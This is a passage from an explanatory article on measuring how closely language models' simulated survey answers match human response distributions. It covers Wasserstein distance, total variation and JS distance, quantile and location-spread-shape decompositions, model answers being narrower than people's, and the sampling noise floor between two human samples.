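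The normalised distance is an average of the CDF gaps weighted by the step widths, so it lies between the smallest and largest gaps whatever the spacing. For Model A, this range is 0.10 to 0.20, and for Model B it is 0.05 to 0.20. The upper limit is the KS statistic, which gives the worst case for a researcher who trusts the order of the answers but not the spacing. If one model has a smaller gap than another at every boundary, it is closer to the human distribution under any spacing.

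### Options without an order

Many survey questions have options with no order. Hong and colleagues object to W1 because it needs a meaningful distance between options, which multiple-choice answers often lack. However, one of their own two test statistics, KS, also requires an order, which they get by converting the options A to D into numbers.

When the options have no natural order, W1 depends on how we number them. Meister and colleagues reproduce an international survey question that asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. In that order, the shares were 0.67, 0.06, 0.25 and 0.02 in Japan, and 0.39, 0.09, 0.47 and 0.05 in Britain. W1 between the two countries is 0.56 if we number the options as listed, but 0.37 if we put "not a moral issue" between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which is at least as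 sensible. The total variation distance is 0.28 in both cases.

This problem affects much of the published work that uses OpinionQA. Merzlyakova and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of its answer sets are ordinal, but the dataset numbers the rest too. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants to reach a top executive position: having children early in her career, waiting until she is well established, or not having children at all. The dataset codes these as 1, 2 and 3. If people answer "early", the W1 distance is therefore twice as large for a model that answers "not at all" as for one that answers "wait".

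Options such as "hard to say" are awkward when a question's other answers are clearly ordered. Santurkar and colleagues put hedging options at the mean of the other options, which is reasonable for "about the same" but not for someone who has no opinion. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measures distances between individual respondents' sets of answers. It treats an agree-disagree question with a "hard to say" option as unordered, because that option has no place on the scale. This avoids inventing a position for "hard to say" but discards the order of the other answers, so "agree" becomes as far from "strongly agree" as from "strongly disagree".

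Refusals have no position either, and most studies that use W1 leave them out, so a model that refuses half the time can have a distance of zero if its remaining answers match. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested how far different prompts moved models towards people's answers in the World Values Survey. When asked to predict how a person from a given country would answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved 0.075 closer and GPT-5.4 moved 0.073. But Gemini gave a usable answer only 79.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 96.7% of the time. The paper reports this coverage beside the distances; without it, the two models would look about equally good.

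### The case for total variation

Meister and colleagues used total variation for all their comparisons, which they consider easy to interpret and suited to survey data. They argue mainly against KL divergence. In their example, people choose three options with shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and a model gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The distributions are nearly identical, and the total variation is only 0.05, but the KL divergence is infinite. Such zeros are common in surveys, where sometimes nobody picks an option, and in models' own estimates of the shares.

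This is a good reason to avoid KL divergence, but not to prefer total variation to W1, which is also 0.05 if the three options are ordered and one step apart. A stronger reason to use total variation is that it works on every multiple-choice question, so a benchmark that mixes ordered and unordered questions can use one measure throughout.

The drawback of total variation is that it ignores how wrong an answer is. In one dataset, people rate on a four-point scale how likely they are to read a particular book. Models told to answer as Democrats chose "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33% of the Democrats surveyed, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. Total variation would count the 20 missing percentage points at "very unlikely" the same whether they had moved to "somewhat unlikely" or to "very likely", though the difference would matter a great deal to a publisher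 estimating demand.

### Choosing by question type

Several recent studies use W1 where the answers have an order and another measure where they do not. Williams and colleagues use 193 questions from the World Values Survey, with normalised W1 for the ordered ones and total variation for the 18 categorical ones. Wedgwood and colleagues do the same for their 101 questions. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which compares predicted party preferences with survey data, uses W1 for voters' age and income and JS distance for gender and education. Levels of education usually have an order, so deciding which answers to treat as ordered involves judgement.

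Averaging normalised W1 for ordered questions with total variation for unordered ones can mislead. For the same pair of distributions, normalised W1 can never exceed total variation, because no misplaced answer moves farther than the full width of the scale, and it is usually much smaller. Model A's normalised W1 is 0.14, for example, while its total variation is 0.35. The gap is larger when a model gives only one answer, as in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, which collected a single response for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. In the running example, a lone answer of 3 has a normalised W1 of 0.24 and a total variation of 0.70. Unordered questions therefore tend to add more to an average, and a topic with many of them can look harder for a model for that reason alone. This doesn't apply to questions with two options, for which the two measures are equal.

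*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), a study of reward models, avoids this by giving each dataset its own alignment score. Reward models score a language model's outputs during training according to what people are expected to prefer. The study uses W1 for 493 ordered questions from OpinionQA and JS distance for a dataset of rated conversations.

### Reporting several measures

Another approach is to apply more than one measure to every question. Merzlyakova and colleagues did this for 158 OpinionQA questions about gender, using normalised W1, JS distance and the average of the two. They tested three small open models in several answer formats. The results below are for two of the models answering in free text, which another model then matched to the survey's options.

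| Distance from the people | Normalised W1 | JS distance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.249 | 0.508 | 0.379 |
| Llama 8B | 0.272 | 0.475 | 0.373 |

Mistral is closer to the human responses by W1 and Llama is closer by JS distance, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. Averaging the two measures hides this disagreement and makes the models look almost the same. The average also depends more on JS distances in practice, because they are about twice as large here and so supply roughly two thirds of it.

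Part of the reversal may come from refusals, which the study leaves out of W1 but includes in JS distance. Of Mistral's 3,160 answers, 160 were classed as refusals, and Llama had 51. Merzlyakova and colleagues consider the effect of refusals on the distances modest, but JS distance is sensitive to answers that people rarely give. If no people refused, a model that refused 5% of the time and otherwise matched them would have a JS distance of 0.16 and a total variation of 0.05.

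Scores from different measures are not directly comparable. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (2026) found that models consistently looked better aligned with human experts under a JS-based score than under a chi-square-based score, which gives extra weight to differences on rare answers. The two scores also use different formulas to convert distances to a 0-to-1 scale, so the higher JS-based score is not evidence of a better fit.

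When two measures seem to contradict each other, it helps to check whether they could describe the same answers. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with public opinion in Asia. For a very small Llama model in Taiwan, it reports a nearly perfect W1-based score of 0.95, but also JS divergences (squared JS distances) of 0.88 for English prompts and 0.81 for Chinese prompts, which are close to the maximum of 1. JS divergence in base 2 never exceeds total variation, so at least 81% of the model's answers would have to move to a different option to match the human distribution. Each would move at least one step, which on a five-point question would limit the W1-based score to about 0.80. A score of 0.95 would require a scale with more than 15 options. The figures probably come from different questions, since the paper links the high scores to non-religious questions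 and discusses the divergences in connection with religion.

For ordered answers, reporting measures of different things separately is more useful than combining them into one score. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports normalised W1 together with the differences in means and standard deviations. The difference in means alone is enough to distinguish the two invented models, as it is 0.05 for Model A and 0.55 for Model B.

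## What the single number hides about centre, middle half and tails

Models A and B are both 0.55 steps from the people, but they would mislead a researcher in different ways. A campaign that relied on Model A would conclude that its proposal had no strong opponents, when one person in ten strongly disagrees. A campaign that relied on Model B would expect twice as many strong supporters as there are. Model A's average is much closer to the people's, so it is the better choice for a researcher who needs only the average, but it is no use for estimating how many people hold strong views.

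### Splitting the distance by quantile bands

The quantile form of W1 averages the gap between human and model answers along a line running from the lowest answer to the highest. Cutting the line into bands shows where the distance arises, because the contributions of the bands add up to the whole:

W1 = lower quarter (u from 0 to 0.25) + middle half (0.25 to 0.75) + upper quarter (0.75 to 1)

Each contribution is the integral of |Q(u) − R(u)| over that band, where Q is the human quantile function and R is the model's. For Model A, the gap is one step at places 1–30, 61–70 and 86–100 in the line of 100 people, and zero elsewhere. Of the 55 places with a gap, 25 are in the lower quarter, 15 in the middle half and 15 in the upper quarter.

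| Contribution to W1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quarter | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Middle half | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Upper quarter | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share from the tails | 73% | 45% |

The two outer quarters make up half the line, so a model whose answers were off by the same amount everywhere would have 50% of its distance in the tails. Model B is close to that, while Model A's errors are concentrated in the tails.

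Keeping the sign of each gap shows the direction of the error. Model A's answers are 0.25 too high in the lower quarter and 0.15 too low in the upper quarter, so both tails are too close to the centre. In the middle half, the errors partly cancel, leaving −0.05. The three signed figures add up to 0.05, which is the difference in means. Model B's gaps are all upward, so its signed figures add up to the full 0.55.

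The interquartile range (IQR) gives a quicker check on the middle half of the responses, which runs from 2 to 4 for people, 3 to 4 for Model A and 3 to 5 for Model B. Model A's IQR is therefore 1, compared with 2 for people. Model B's IQR is also 2, so reporting only the width would hide that its middle half has shifted up by 1. It is better to report both quartiles.

A correct IQR also doesn't guarantee correct tails. If a model reproduced the human responses but changed every 1 to a 2 and every 5 to a 4, its quartiles would still be 2 and 4, but none of its responses would express a strong opinion. Its Wasserstein distance from the human distribution would be 0.25, all of it from the outer quarters of the responses.

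### Separating a shift from a narrowing

The IQR is the width of the central interval that holds the middle 50% of answers. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) uses central intervals of every size to separate a shift from a change in dispersion. For W1, it compares the ends of each human interval with the ends of the model interval that holds the same share of answers. If both ends are higher in the model, the smaller of the two rises counts as shift. Any remaining movement changes the interval's width, so it counts as dispersion.

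For Model A, this gives a shift of 0 and a dispersion of 0.55. Its intervals either match the people's or are narrower, and none has both ends shifted in the same direction. For Model B, the shift is 0.50 and the dispersion is 0.05. The small dispersion arises because Model B gives the answer 1 only half as often as people do, which raises the lower end of the widest intervals, while their upper end is already at 5 and can't rise.

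The quantile bands show which respondents' answers the model fails to reproduce, while this split shows what kind of error it makes. Both are in scale points, and the parts of each add up to W1.

### Location, spread and shape

Squared W2 has an exact decomposition into three terms, and studies of language models have started to report it. W2 squares each gap before averaging, so for answers on a line

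W2² = the integral from u = 0 to u = 1 of [Q(u) − R(u)]² du

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the human answers, and ν and τ those of the model's. Each quantile function can be written as its mean plus its standard deviation times a standardised curve:

Q(u) = μ + σ q(u) and R(u) = ν + τ r(u)

Both q and r average 0 over the line and have a variance of 1. The gap at u is then (μ − ν) + [σ q(u) − τ r(u)]. Squaring it and averaging over the line removes the cross term between the two parts, because q and r average 0. This leaves

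W2² = (μ − ν)² + σ² + τ² − 2στρ

where ρ is the average of q(u) × r(u), which is the correlation between human and model answers paired by rank. Since σ² + τ² equals (σ − τ)² + 2στ, the expression becomes

W2² = (μ − ν)² + (σ − τ)² + 2στ(1 − ρ)

The terms measure differences in location, spread and shape, and none of them can be negative. The shape term is zero when one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, as any two bell curves are. The formula then reduces to the one Panaretos and Zemel give for such families.

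The standard deviation is 1.19 for the people, 0.60 for Model A and 1.14 for Model B. The correlation ρ is 0.86 for Model A and 0.91 for Model B.

| Term of W2² | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.003 | 0.303 |
| Spread | 0.354 | 0.003 |
| Shape | 0.194 | 0.245 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The totals are equal because no gap in either model exceeds one step, and squaring a one-step gap doesn't change it. Only the breakdown distinguishes the models. Nearly two thirds of Model A's total comes from its narrow spread, and over half of Model B's comes from its mean.

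Model B has a large shape term, even though its answers differ from the people's only by moving up, because the scale has just five points. When the two sets of answers are each sorted and paired in order, 55% of the pairs differ by one step and 45% are equal, so no single shift can fit both. Lowering every model answer by 0.55 would remove the location term but leave a squared distance of almost 0.25. On a short scale, part of the shape term therefore comes from answers being whole numbers, and a shape share of 30% or 40% does not prove that opinions are distributed differently.

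### Answers that are far off

When some answers are wrong by several steps, W2 rises faster than W1. Suppose one model gets 40% of answers wrong by one step each, and another gets 10% wrong by four steps each. W1 is 0.4 for both. W2 is 0.63 for the first and 1.26 for the second, because one four-step error counts as much as sixteen one-step errors. W2 is the better measure if a few large errors do more harm than many small ones, as they might for a company deciding how much stock to hold.

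A single extreme answer can raise even W1 without limit when answers are open-ended numbers, but not when the scale is bounded. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had language models take part in laboratory experiments on business decisions. In one, 40 simulated sellers each set the lowest price they would accept in 60 auctions, where no bidder would pay more than 100. For auctions with seven bidders, Llama 70B's distance from the human prices was 17.4 at a temperature of 1.0 and 6.0 × 10²⁰ at 1.5. The second figure is based on about 600 prices, and a single price of around 4 × 10²³ would be enough to produce it.

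Trimming protects against such answers by ignoring a share t of the line at each end and averaging the gap over the rest:

trimmed W1 = [the integral from t to 1 − t of |Q(u) − R(u)| du] / (1 − 2t)

But trimming also removes the part of the line where a narrowed distribution goes wrong.

| Share trimmed at each end | None | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

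Trimming a tenth of the answers from each end breaks the tie in favour of the model whose answers include no strong opinions. There is no reason to trim answers to a survey question with fixed options. For open-ended numbers, it is safer to set a rule in advance for rejecting impossible answers, such as any price above 100 in these auctions, and to report how many answers the rule removed.

Small samples are another reason to treat tail figures with care. An estimated percentile falls on or between answers in the sample, and answers in the tails are far apart, so estimates there vary more from sample to sample. With 100 people from a bell-shaped distribution, the standard error of the median is about 0.13 standard deviations, while that of the 95th percentile is about 0.21. On a five-point scale, the estimated share of a rare answer depends on very few people. If 10% of a population would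 answer 1, a sample of 50 contains five such people on average, but nearly one sample in four contains at most two or at least eight. In the groups of ten respondents that Czolgowski and Iyasele accepted, each outer quarter consists of two or three people.

In a small survey, a tail band is too noisy to interpret for a single question. Averaging each band over many questions makes it easier to see whether a model systematically narrows its answers, although noise also adds to the average gap in every band.

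### How much narrower are models' answers?

Kamath and colleagues found that reasoning models' likelihood ratings almost never varied as much as people's, and the same pattern appears in surveys and behavioural experiments. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured it in four public datasets. A model received descriptions of real participants and predicted each one's answers. The Megastudy covers 18 studies of one pool of participants, and Twin-2K-500 is a long survey of people from the same pool. SocSci210 is a collection of social science experiments, and they used 40 that the model had not been trained on. The fourth dataset comes from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES).

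| Median over questions | Megastudy | Twin-2K-500 | SocSci210 | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Tuned Qwen 14B | GPT-3 |
| Number of questions | 133 | 49 | 556 | 4 |
| Model SD / human SD | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Normalised W1 | 0.131 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.089 |
| Location share of W2² | 16.9% | 36.6% | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| Spread share of W2² | 35.8% | 25.5% | 36.8% | 3.9% |
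| Shape share of W2² | 32.6% | 31.9% | 29.1% | 59.5% |

In the three larger datasets, the models' standard deviation (SD) was typically between a half and two thirds of the people's. The figure for SocSci210 is slightly too high, because it leaves out 28 questions on which the model gave every participant the same answer. GPT-4.1 ran at temperature zero in the Megastudy, so all the variation in its answers comes from differences between the descriptions. A higher temperature would have added some variation, though probably not much, because answers usually vary little between runs of the same description.

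GPT-3, by far the oldest model, matched the human spread almost exactly. But there are only four ANES questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the shape share runs from 32% to 89%, so this result is weak evidence about whether older models reproduce variety better.

Shifting and stretching a simulated sample until its mean and spread match those of a small human sample would still leave the shape term, whose median share ranges from 29% to 60%. Some of that share comes from whole-number answers, as with Model B. Ahn and colleagues separately tested whether the shapes differ, using a method that allows for rounding. They shifted and narrowed the human answers to each question until they had the model's mean and spread, then rounded them back onto the scale. If the model merely compressed human opinion, its answers should resemble these. They compared skewness, which measures how lopsided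 a distribution is. Across the Megastudy questions, the skewness of the compressed human answers correlated at 0.75 with that of the originals, while the skewness of the model's answers correlated at only 0.40. In SocSci210 the figures were 0.63 and −0.03. The models therefore get the shape wrong, although the W2² shares probably exaggerate by how much.

Matching the spread doesn't ensure a good match overall. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on participants' answers to an earlier survey, its typical spread in the Megastudy rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the average gap between the model's mean and the human mean also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 0–100 scale. Since W1 is never smaller than the gap in means, the average normalised distance after fine-tuning must have been at least 0.203.

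Many studies would not detect that model responses vary less than human ones. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of people. In 35 of them, the most demanding check compared only averages or other group-level figures, while in 11 it compared distributions. Where papers report spread, the differences can be large. In one replication of psychology and management experiments, standard deviations within groups were 45% lower for GPT-4 and 52% lower for Claude than in the original human data. In another study, where people and models estimated quantities, several models had an IQR of zero on questions where the human IQR was between 108 and 884.

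### Right effects, wrong spread

A model can reproduce an experiment's conclusion while missing most of the variation in the responses. Zhang and colleagues tested this with nine experiments on inventory, auctions, queues, forecasting and supply chains, which several research groups had recently repeated with new participants. They gave 11 models, all now old, the same tasks and instructions as the people and collected the same number of answers. They checked whether each experiment's main result held for the model and computed W1 between the model's answers and the human ones.

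In one task, participants decide how many units of a product to stock when demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12, the most profitable order is 225, but people usually order less. Ten of the 11 models did too. Llama 70B ordered 164 units on average and GPT-4 ordered 184. Human orders were spread over a wide range, while even the strongest models repeatedly chose the same few quantities. The Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 35 units for Llama 70B and 85 for GPT-4.

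For Llama 70B, Zhang and colleagues report that dispersion accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments: this stocking task, the auctions with a minimum price, a forecasting task and a four-stage supply chain. Errors in the mean dominated in two experiments, and the other three were mixed. These figures show which kind of error was larger, but they aren't exact shares of the distance. The paper measures mean mismatch and dispersion mismatch as the absolute differences in means and standard deviations, which don't generally add up to W1. For the invented Model A, these differences are 0.05 and 0.59, and the second alone exceeds the whole distance of 0.55.

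The distinction matters when trying to improve a model. Telling Llama 70B to explain its reasoning before answering mostly changed its averages. In an inventory experiment, its average order under one payment scheme rose from 7.9 to 9.5 units, closer to what people ordered, and at a temperature of 1.0 the distance fell from 1.97 to 0.62. Dispersion improved in only some of the experiments, possibly because of a habit in the written reasoning. Another model scored that reasoning for various habits, and the one most consistently associated with a large distance was settling on a single quantity and repeating it because the situation was uncertain. People in these experiments tend instead to react to the last round's result, even when they would do better not to.

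Raising the temperature widens the spread more directly, though the added variation is still between runs rather than between people. It can also produce nonsense. With the best sampling settings found at each temperature, the distance for the small model Qwen 7B in the high-profit stocking task fell from 35 units at a temperature of 0.5 to 17 at 3.0. But in one version of the supply-chain game, it rose from 8 at 0.5 to over 32,000 at 4.0.

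### Why typical answers can look more human than people do

Some tests reward a model for narrowing its answers. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, used one that they call a Turing test. It draws one answer from the model and one from the human data, and the model wins if its answer is the more common of the two among people. With h and m again standing for the human and model shares,

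win rate = Σ m(i) × h(j), summed over all pairs in which h(i) > h(j)

Applying the same formula to the human data in place of the model's provides a reference point. On the five-point question, the formula gives these results.

| | Win rate | W1 from the people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| A model that always answers 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

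Because the most common human answer can never lose, giving it every time produces the highest win rate in the table, but also the largest distance.

The same conflict appeared in a November 2026 study of current models. The study used human data from five economic games, in which players decide how much money to share, entrust to someone else, risk or contribute to a common pool. Two of the games have two roles, so there are seven decisions. Eight language models, two of them with two reasoning settings each, made every decision 50 times. The study compared them with decision models, a new type of AI model that assigns a probability to each option directly instead of writing an answer.

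All the language models beat the four leading decision models on this test, and several had higher win rates than the people. But on W1, the leading decision models were significantly closer to the people than the language models were in 79 of 80 comparisons, with no significant difference in the other. The published differences also imply that choosing uniformly at random would have been closer to the human answers than any of the language models was, by about 8 to 18% of the answer range. This is partly because human choices in some of these games are spread quite evenly.

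The language models did poorly in the games partly because they received no descriptions of different players, so their answers could vary only between runs. But that design choice doesn't fully explain the narrowing. In a survey about household spending, Saxena and colleagues gave each model 1,000 different personas, and most of the language models were still farther from the human answers, measured by KL divergence, than a uniform distribution was. GLM Flash and Gemini Argon did much better than the other language models and were closer to the human answers than the uniform distribution, so a language model's distribution does not have to be narrow.

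### Are the human tails real?

One objection is that some extreme human answers are not opinions. A respondent who clicks at random will sometimes choose "strongly disagree", and a model that never gives that answer may reflect people's opinions better than the raw data do.

Inattention can be common. Saxena and colleagues also used an experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between two versions of the job with different wages and working arrangements. Some chose the less flexible version even when it paid $5 an hour less. A person choosing at random would do this half the time, so the original researchers doubled that share to estimate that 25–30% of applicants were not paying attention. The same estimate was zero for every language model.

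If a quarter of the people picked one of the five answers at random, removing them would reduce Model A's distance on the five-point question from 0.55 to 0.47. At most half of the people can have answered at random, because random answers fall equally on all five options and only 10% of the answers are 1s. If half did, removing them would still leave a distance of 0.30.

Real data from the job experiment support this. The researchers removed the estimated inattention before computing W1, and the language models still fitted worse than the leading decision models. As the wage gap changed, people moved gradually from one job to the other, whereas the language models switched almost all at once. Attentive applicants evidently differed in how much they valued flexibility, and the language models reproduced little of that difference.

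Repeated surveys provide another check on how much of the gap is noise. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues found that 61% of the variance around each question's average was stable between the two occasions. If the rest were all noise, removing it would leave a standard deviation about 78% as large as the observed one (the square root of 0.61). The model's typical spread on this survey was 58% of the human spread. The comparison is rough, because the 78% pools all the questions and the 58% is a median. It also isn't a clean measure of inattention, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons and a habit of ticking extreme boxes can be stable. But it suggests that noise explains only part of the gap.

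The objection is much stronger where people nearly all agree, because careless answers could then account for the whole distance. Singaporeans, for example, nearly all agreed that a man may not beat his wife. If 7% of them had answered at random and everyone else had said "never", as GPT-5.4 always did, the human average would have been about 1.3, which is what the survey found.

Whether to remove careless answers depends on what the simulation is for. Someone predicting the result of an actual survey should keep them, because the result will include them, while someone estimating opinion should screen them out using attention checks or repeated questions. Deleting answers merely because they are extreme would also remove genuine minorities and make a narrow model look better than it is. Comparing two human samples does not separate careless answers from genuine ones, because samples with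 the same share of careless respondents can match closely in the tails even if those answers are not anyone's opinion.

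## Why two samples of people are never at distance zero

Suppose a polling company asks two random groups of 100 people each the five-point question, and both groups come from a population whose answers have the human shares in the running example. Any difference between the groups is due to chance, but they will give the same number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s only about once in 24,000 tries. The Wasserstein distance between their response distributions averages about 0.18 scale points. This average is the noise floor, the distance expected between two finite samples from the same population.

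Chance differences between samples don't average out, because W1 is never negative. On a yes/no question, W1 is the size of the gap between the two groups' shares of "yes". If one pair of groups differs by +5 percentage points and another by −5, the average difference is zero, but the average distance is 0.05. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, calculates that if half of a population would say "yes", two groups of 100 people drawn from it will be about 0.056 apart on average. The true distance is zero, so the measured distance is biased upwards.

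Averaging over more questions doesn't remove this bias, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. If every question had the same response distribution as the running example, two groups of 30 people would have an average OpinionQA score of about 0.92 against each other, however many questions the survey had. We therefore shouldn't expect a second group of people to score 1, and a model's score of 0.92 might be as good as theirs.

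### Calculating the noise floor

The distance on an ordered scale is the sum of the gaps between the two CDFs, so its average is the sum of the average gaps at each boundary. Let F be the share of the population at or below a boundary. In a random sample of n people, this share has mean F and variance F(1 − F)/n. The difference between the shares in two independent samples of n and m people has a variance equal to the sum of the two variances, F(1 − F)(1/n + 1/m).

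Unless the samples are very small, this difference roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero. The average absolute value of such a curve is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up the boundaries gives

noise floor ≈ √(2/π) × √(1/n + 1/m) × Σ √[F(k)(1 − F(k))]

The gaps at neighbouring boundaries tend to rise and fall together, but this doesn't affect the result, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

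For the people in the running example, the last part of the formula is as follows.

| Boundary between | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
| √[F(1 − F)] | 0.300 | 0.458 | 0.490 | 0.357 | 1.605 |

Multiplying 1.605 by 0.80 gives 1.28, and the sample sizes determine the rest.

| People in each sample | Noise floor | As a share of Model A's 0.55 |
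|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 10% |

Halving the floor takes four times as many people.

These figures are averages, and the distance varies a good deal from one pair of samples to another. With 100 people in each sample, the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.08, so a distance of 0.10 or 0.27 would not be unusual. With 30 in each, roughly one pair in ten would be at least 0.55 apart, which is as far as Model A is from the population. A researcher who measured 0.55 with samples that small could not be confident that the model differed from people.

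Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, prove the result behind this approximation. When both samples come from one population, the distribution of W1 multiplied by √[nm/(n + m)] converges to a limiting distribution as the samples grow. On an ordered scale, the mean of this limiting distribution leads to the formula above. In their simulations on small two-dimensional grids, the limiting distribution was a good approximation even for small samples.

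On a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral of √[F(1 − F)]. *Improved rates for Wasserstein deconvolution with ordinary smooth error in dimension one* (2014) gives the corresponding limit for one sample and its population, which holds only if this integral is finite. The integral is always finite on a bounded scale, but for open-ended answers such as prices, a population with enough extreme values can make it infinite. The distance then shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size, and Panaretos and Zemel note that it can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

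The floor also depends on how much people disagree. With two samples of 100, it would be 0.23 if half the population answered 1 and the other half 5, but only 0.02 if 95% answered 1 and the rest answered 2. A distance of 0.10 would be unremarkable on the first question but a clear sign of a difference on the second. A researcher therefore can't use one question's floor to judge a distance on another, even if both questions have the same scale and respondents.

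### The design of the comparison moves the floor

The same 100 people can produce very different floors, depending on what a researcher compares them with.

| Comparison | √(1/n + 1/m) | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the sample, 50 people each | 0.200 | 0.26 |
| The sample and another sample of 100 people | 0.141 | 0.18 |
| The sample and the exact population distribution | 0.100 | 0.13 |
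| The sample and its own bootstrap resample | 0.100 | 0.13 |

Comparing two halves of a 100-person sample gives twice the floor of comparing the whole sample with the exact distribution. Each half has only 50 people, and both halves add noise, whereas the exact distribution adds none. A bootstrap resample is a new sample of 100 answers drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. Comparing it with the original sample gives the same floor as comparing the original sample with the exact distribution, because the original sample serves as the population and only the resample adds noise.

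The smaller of two samples largely determines the floor. Suppose a model has the same response distribution as the population. With 10,000 independent model runs and 100 people, the floor is still 0.13, because extra runs can't remove the noise in the human sample. With only 10 runs, the floor rises to 0.42.

These differences matter when a researcher uses two halves of a human sample as the standard for a model. Hung compares the noise between N people and M model answers with the noise between two halves of the N people:

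noise in the model comparison / noise between halves = ½ × √(1 + N/M)

The two are equal only when M is a third of N. With more model answers than that, the halves are noisier than the model comparison and the standard is too lenient, while with fewer it is too strict. In Cummins's study of analytic flexibility, for example, each comparison had 85 people and about 85 simulated respondents, so the distance between random halves of the people would be about 1.4 times the noise floor for the actual comparison.

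Small subgroups can have very high floors. Suppose a group has ten respondents, the fewest that Czolgowski and Iyasele accepted, and the population they come from spreads its answers evenly over a ten-point scale. Even for a perfect model run 100 times, the Wasserstein distance from the ten respondents' answers would average about one scale point, or 0.11 after normalisation.

The formula assumes that answers are independent and count equally. Survey weights raise the floor, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. Repeated runs of one persona aren't independent draws from a simulated population. If 100 personas answer 30 times each and nearly always repeat themselves, the m in the formula should be close to 100, not 3,000.

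When a simulated sample is built from the same people it will be compared with, part of the sampling error cancels. For example, if the human sample happens to include too many religious people, the simulated sample will too. The distance between two independent human samples is then too high a floor, which makes it an easier standard for the model to meet.

### A model can be closer than a second group of people

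On average, a model that outputs the exact population shares is 0.13 from a sample of 100 people, while a second sample of 100 people is 0.18 away. The model is closer because its distribution has no sampling noise. This is the case when researchers ask a model for percentages or read its token probabilities, and nearly the case when they run it thousands of times.

The model can do as well as the second sample without matching the population exactly. Suppose it estimates the five shares as 7%, 19%, 29%, 27% and 18%. Its distance from the population is 0.15, because it puts too few answers at the bottom of the scale and too many at the top. Its average distance from a sample of 100 people is 0.18, the same as the second sample's.

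With smaller samples, this standard becomes very weak. A model that gives 20% for every option uses no information about the respondents, but its average distance from a group of 30 people is about 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a second group of 30 people. The study by Kamath and colleagues used groups this small, although its scale and response distributions were different.

A model that is "as close as another group of people" may therefore be close to the population, or the second group may be too small to show that it isn't. A larger human sample separates these possibilities. With 1,000 people in each sample, a second group would be 0.06 away on average, and the model that is off by 0.15 would be noticeably farther away.

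### The same effect in a preregistered survey study

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, found a similar effect with correlations instead of distances. They wanted to know whether a model could help choose questions for the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of Baltimore City and County residents. GPT-4.1 predicted how each of 1,271 participants from 2025 would answer 22 new questions, using their demographic profiles and their answers to 258 earlier questions. The researchers registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before any of the 1,161 participants had answered the 2026 survey, so the model could not have memorised the results.

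One test ranked the questions by how differently conservatives and liberals answered them. To see how reliable the human ranking was, the researchers randomly split the 2026 respondents in half 1,000 times. The rankings from the two halves had a median correlation of only 0.35, because conservatives and liberals gave similar answers to most of these questions, which were about local matters such as neighbourhood businesses and travel. The ranking from a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 2024 survey had an average correlation of 0.47 with the ranking from half the respondents, so the model predicted one half better than the other half did. Bafna and colleagues explain that this is possible because a prediction "carries no sampling noise of its own".

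The model's ranking could still be better. If two halves correlate at r, a prediction free of noise and error should correlate with one half at about √r. Here r is 0.35, so √r is about 0.59. The model's correlation was between the two.

The result is also weak evidence that models can predict political differences. The researchers added the split-half analysis after registering the study, and the result comes from only one of three versions of the model. The version without fine-tuning, the main one in the registered plan, had a correlation of 0.03 with a half-sample, and the version fine-tuned on the 2025 survey had a correlation of 0.09. Ten of the 22 questions had also appeared in the 2024 survey, so the successful version may have benefited from seeing earlier answers.

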